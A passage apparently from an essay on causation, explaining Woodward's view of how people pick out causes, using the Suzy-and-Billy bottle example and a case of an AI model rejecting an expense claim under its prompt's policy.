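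Woodward doesn't think this makes the choice of a cause subjective in a worrying way. Once someone has stated their question, it can have a correct answer. If the question is what to change, the answer depends partly on who is asking. The employee can't rewrite the policy but can attach a receipt next time. The finance director can delete a sentence from the prompt. The engineer could stop the model from writing "so I should reject it", but that wouldn't help if the model then reached the same decision in other words. Woodward adds that how easy a cause is to intervene on may matter as well as how rare it is, since lightning is rare but hard to prevent.

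None of this can make an event a cause if it played no part in the outcome. Woodward describes unpublished experiments in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, and people name Suzy's throw as the cause however often each of them throws rocks. Likewise, the dinner check played no part in the rejection of the claim for the hotel and the dinner, so it would not become the cause even if the model hardly ever checked dinners or the company had told it not to.
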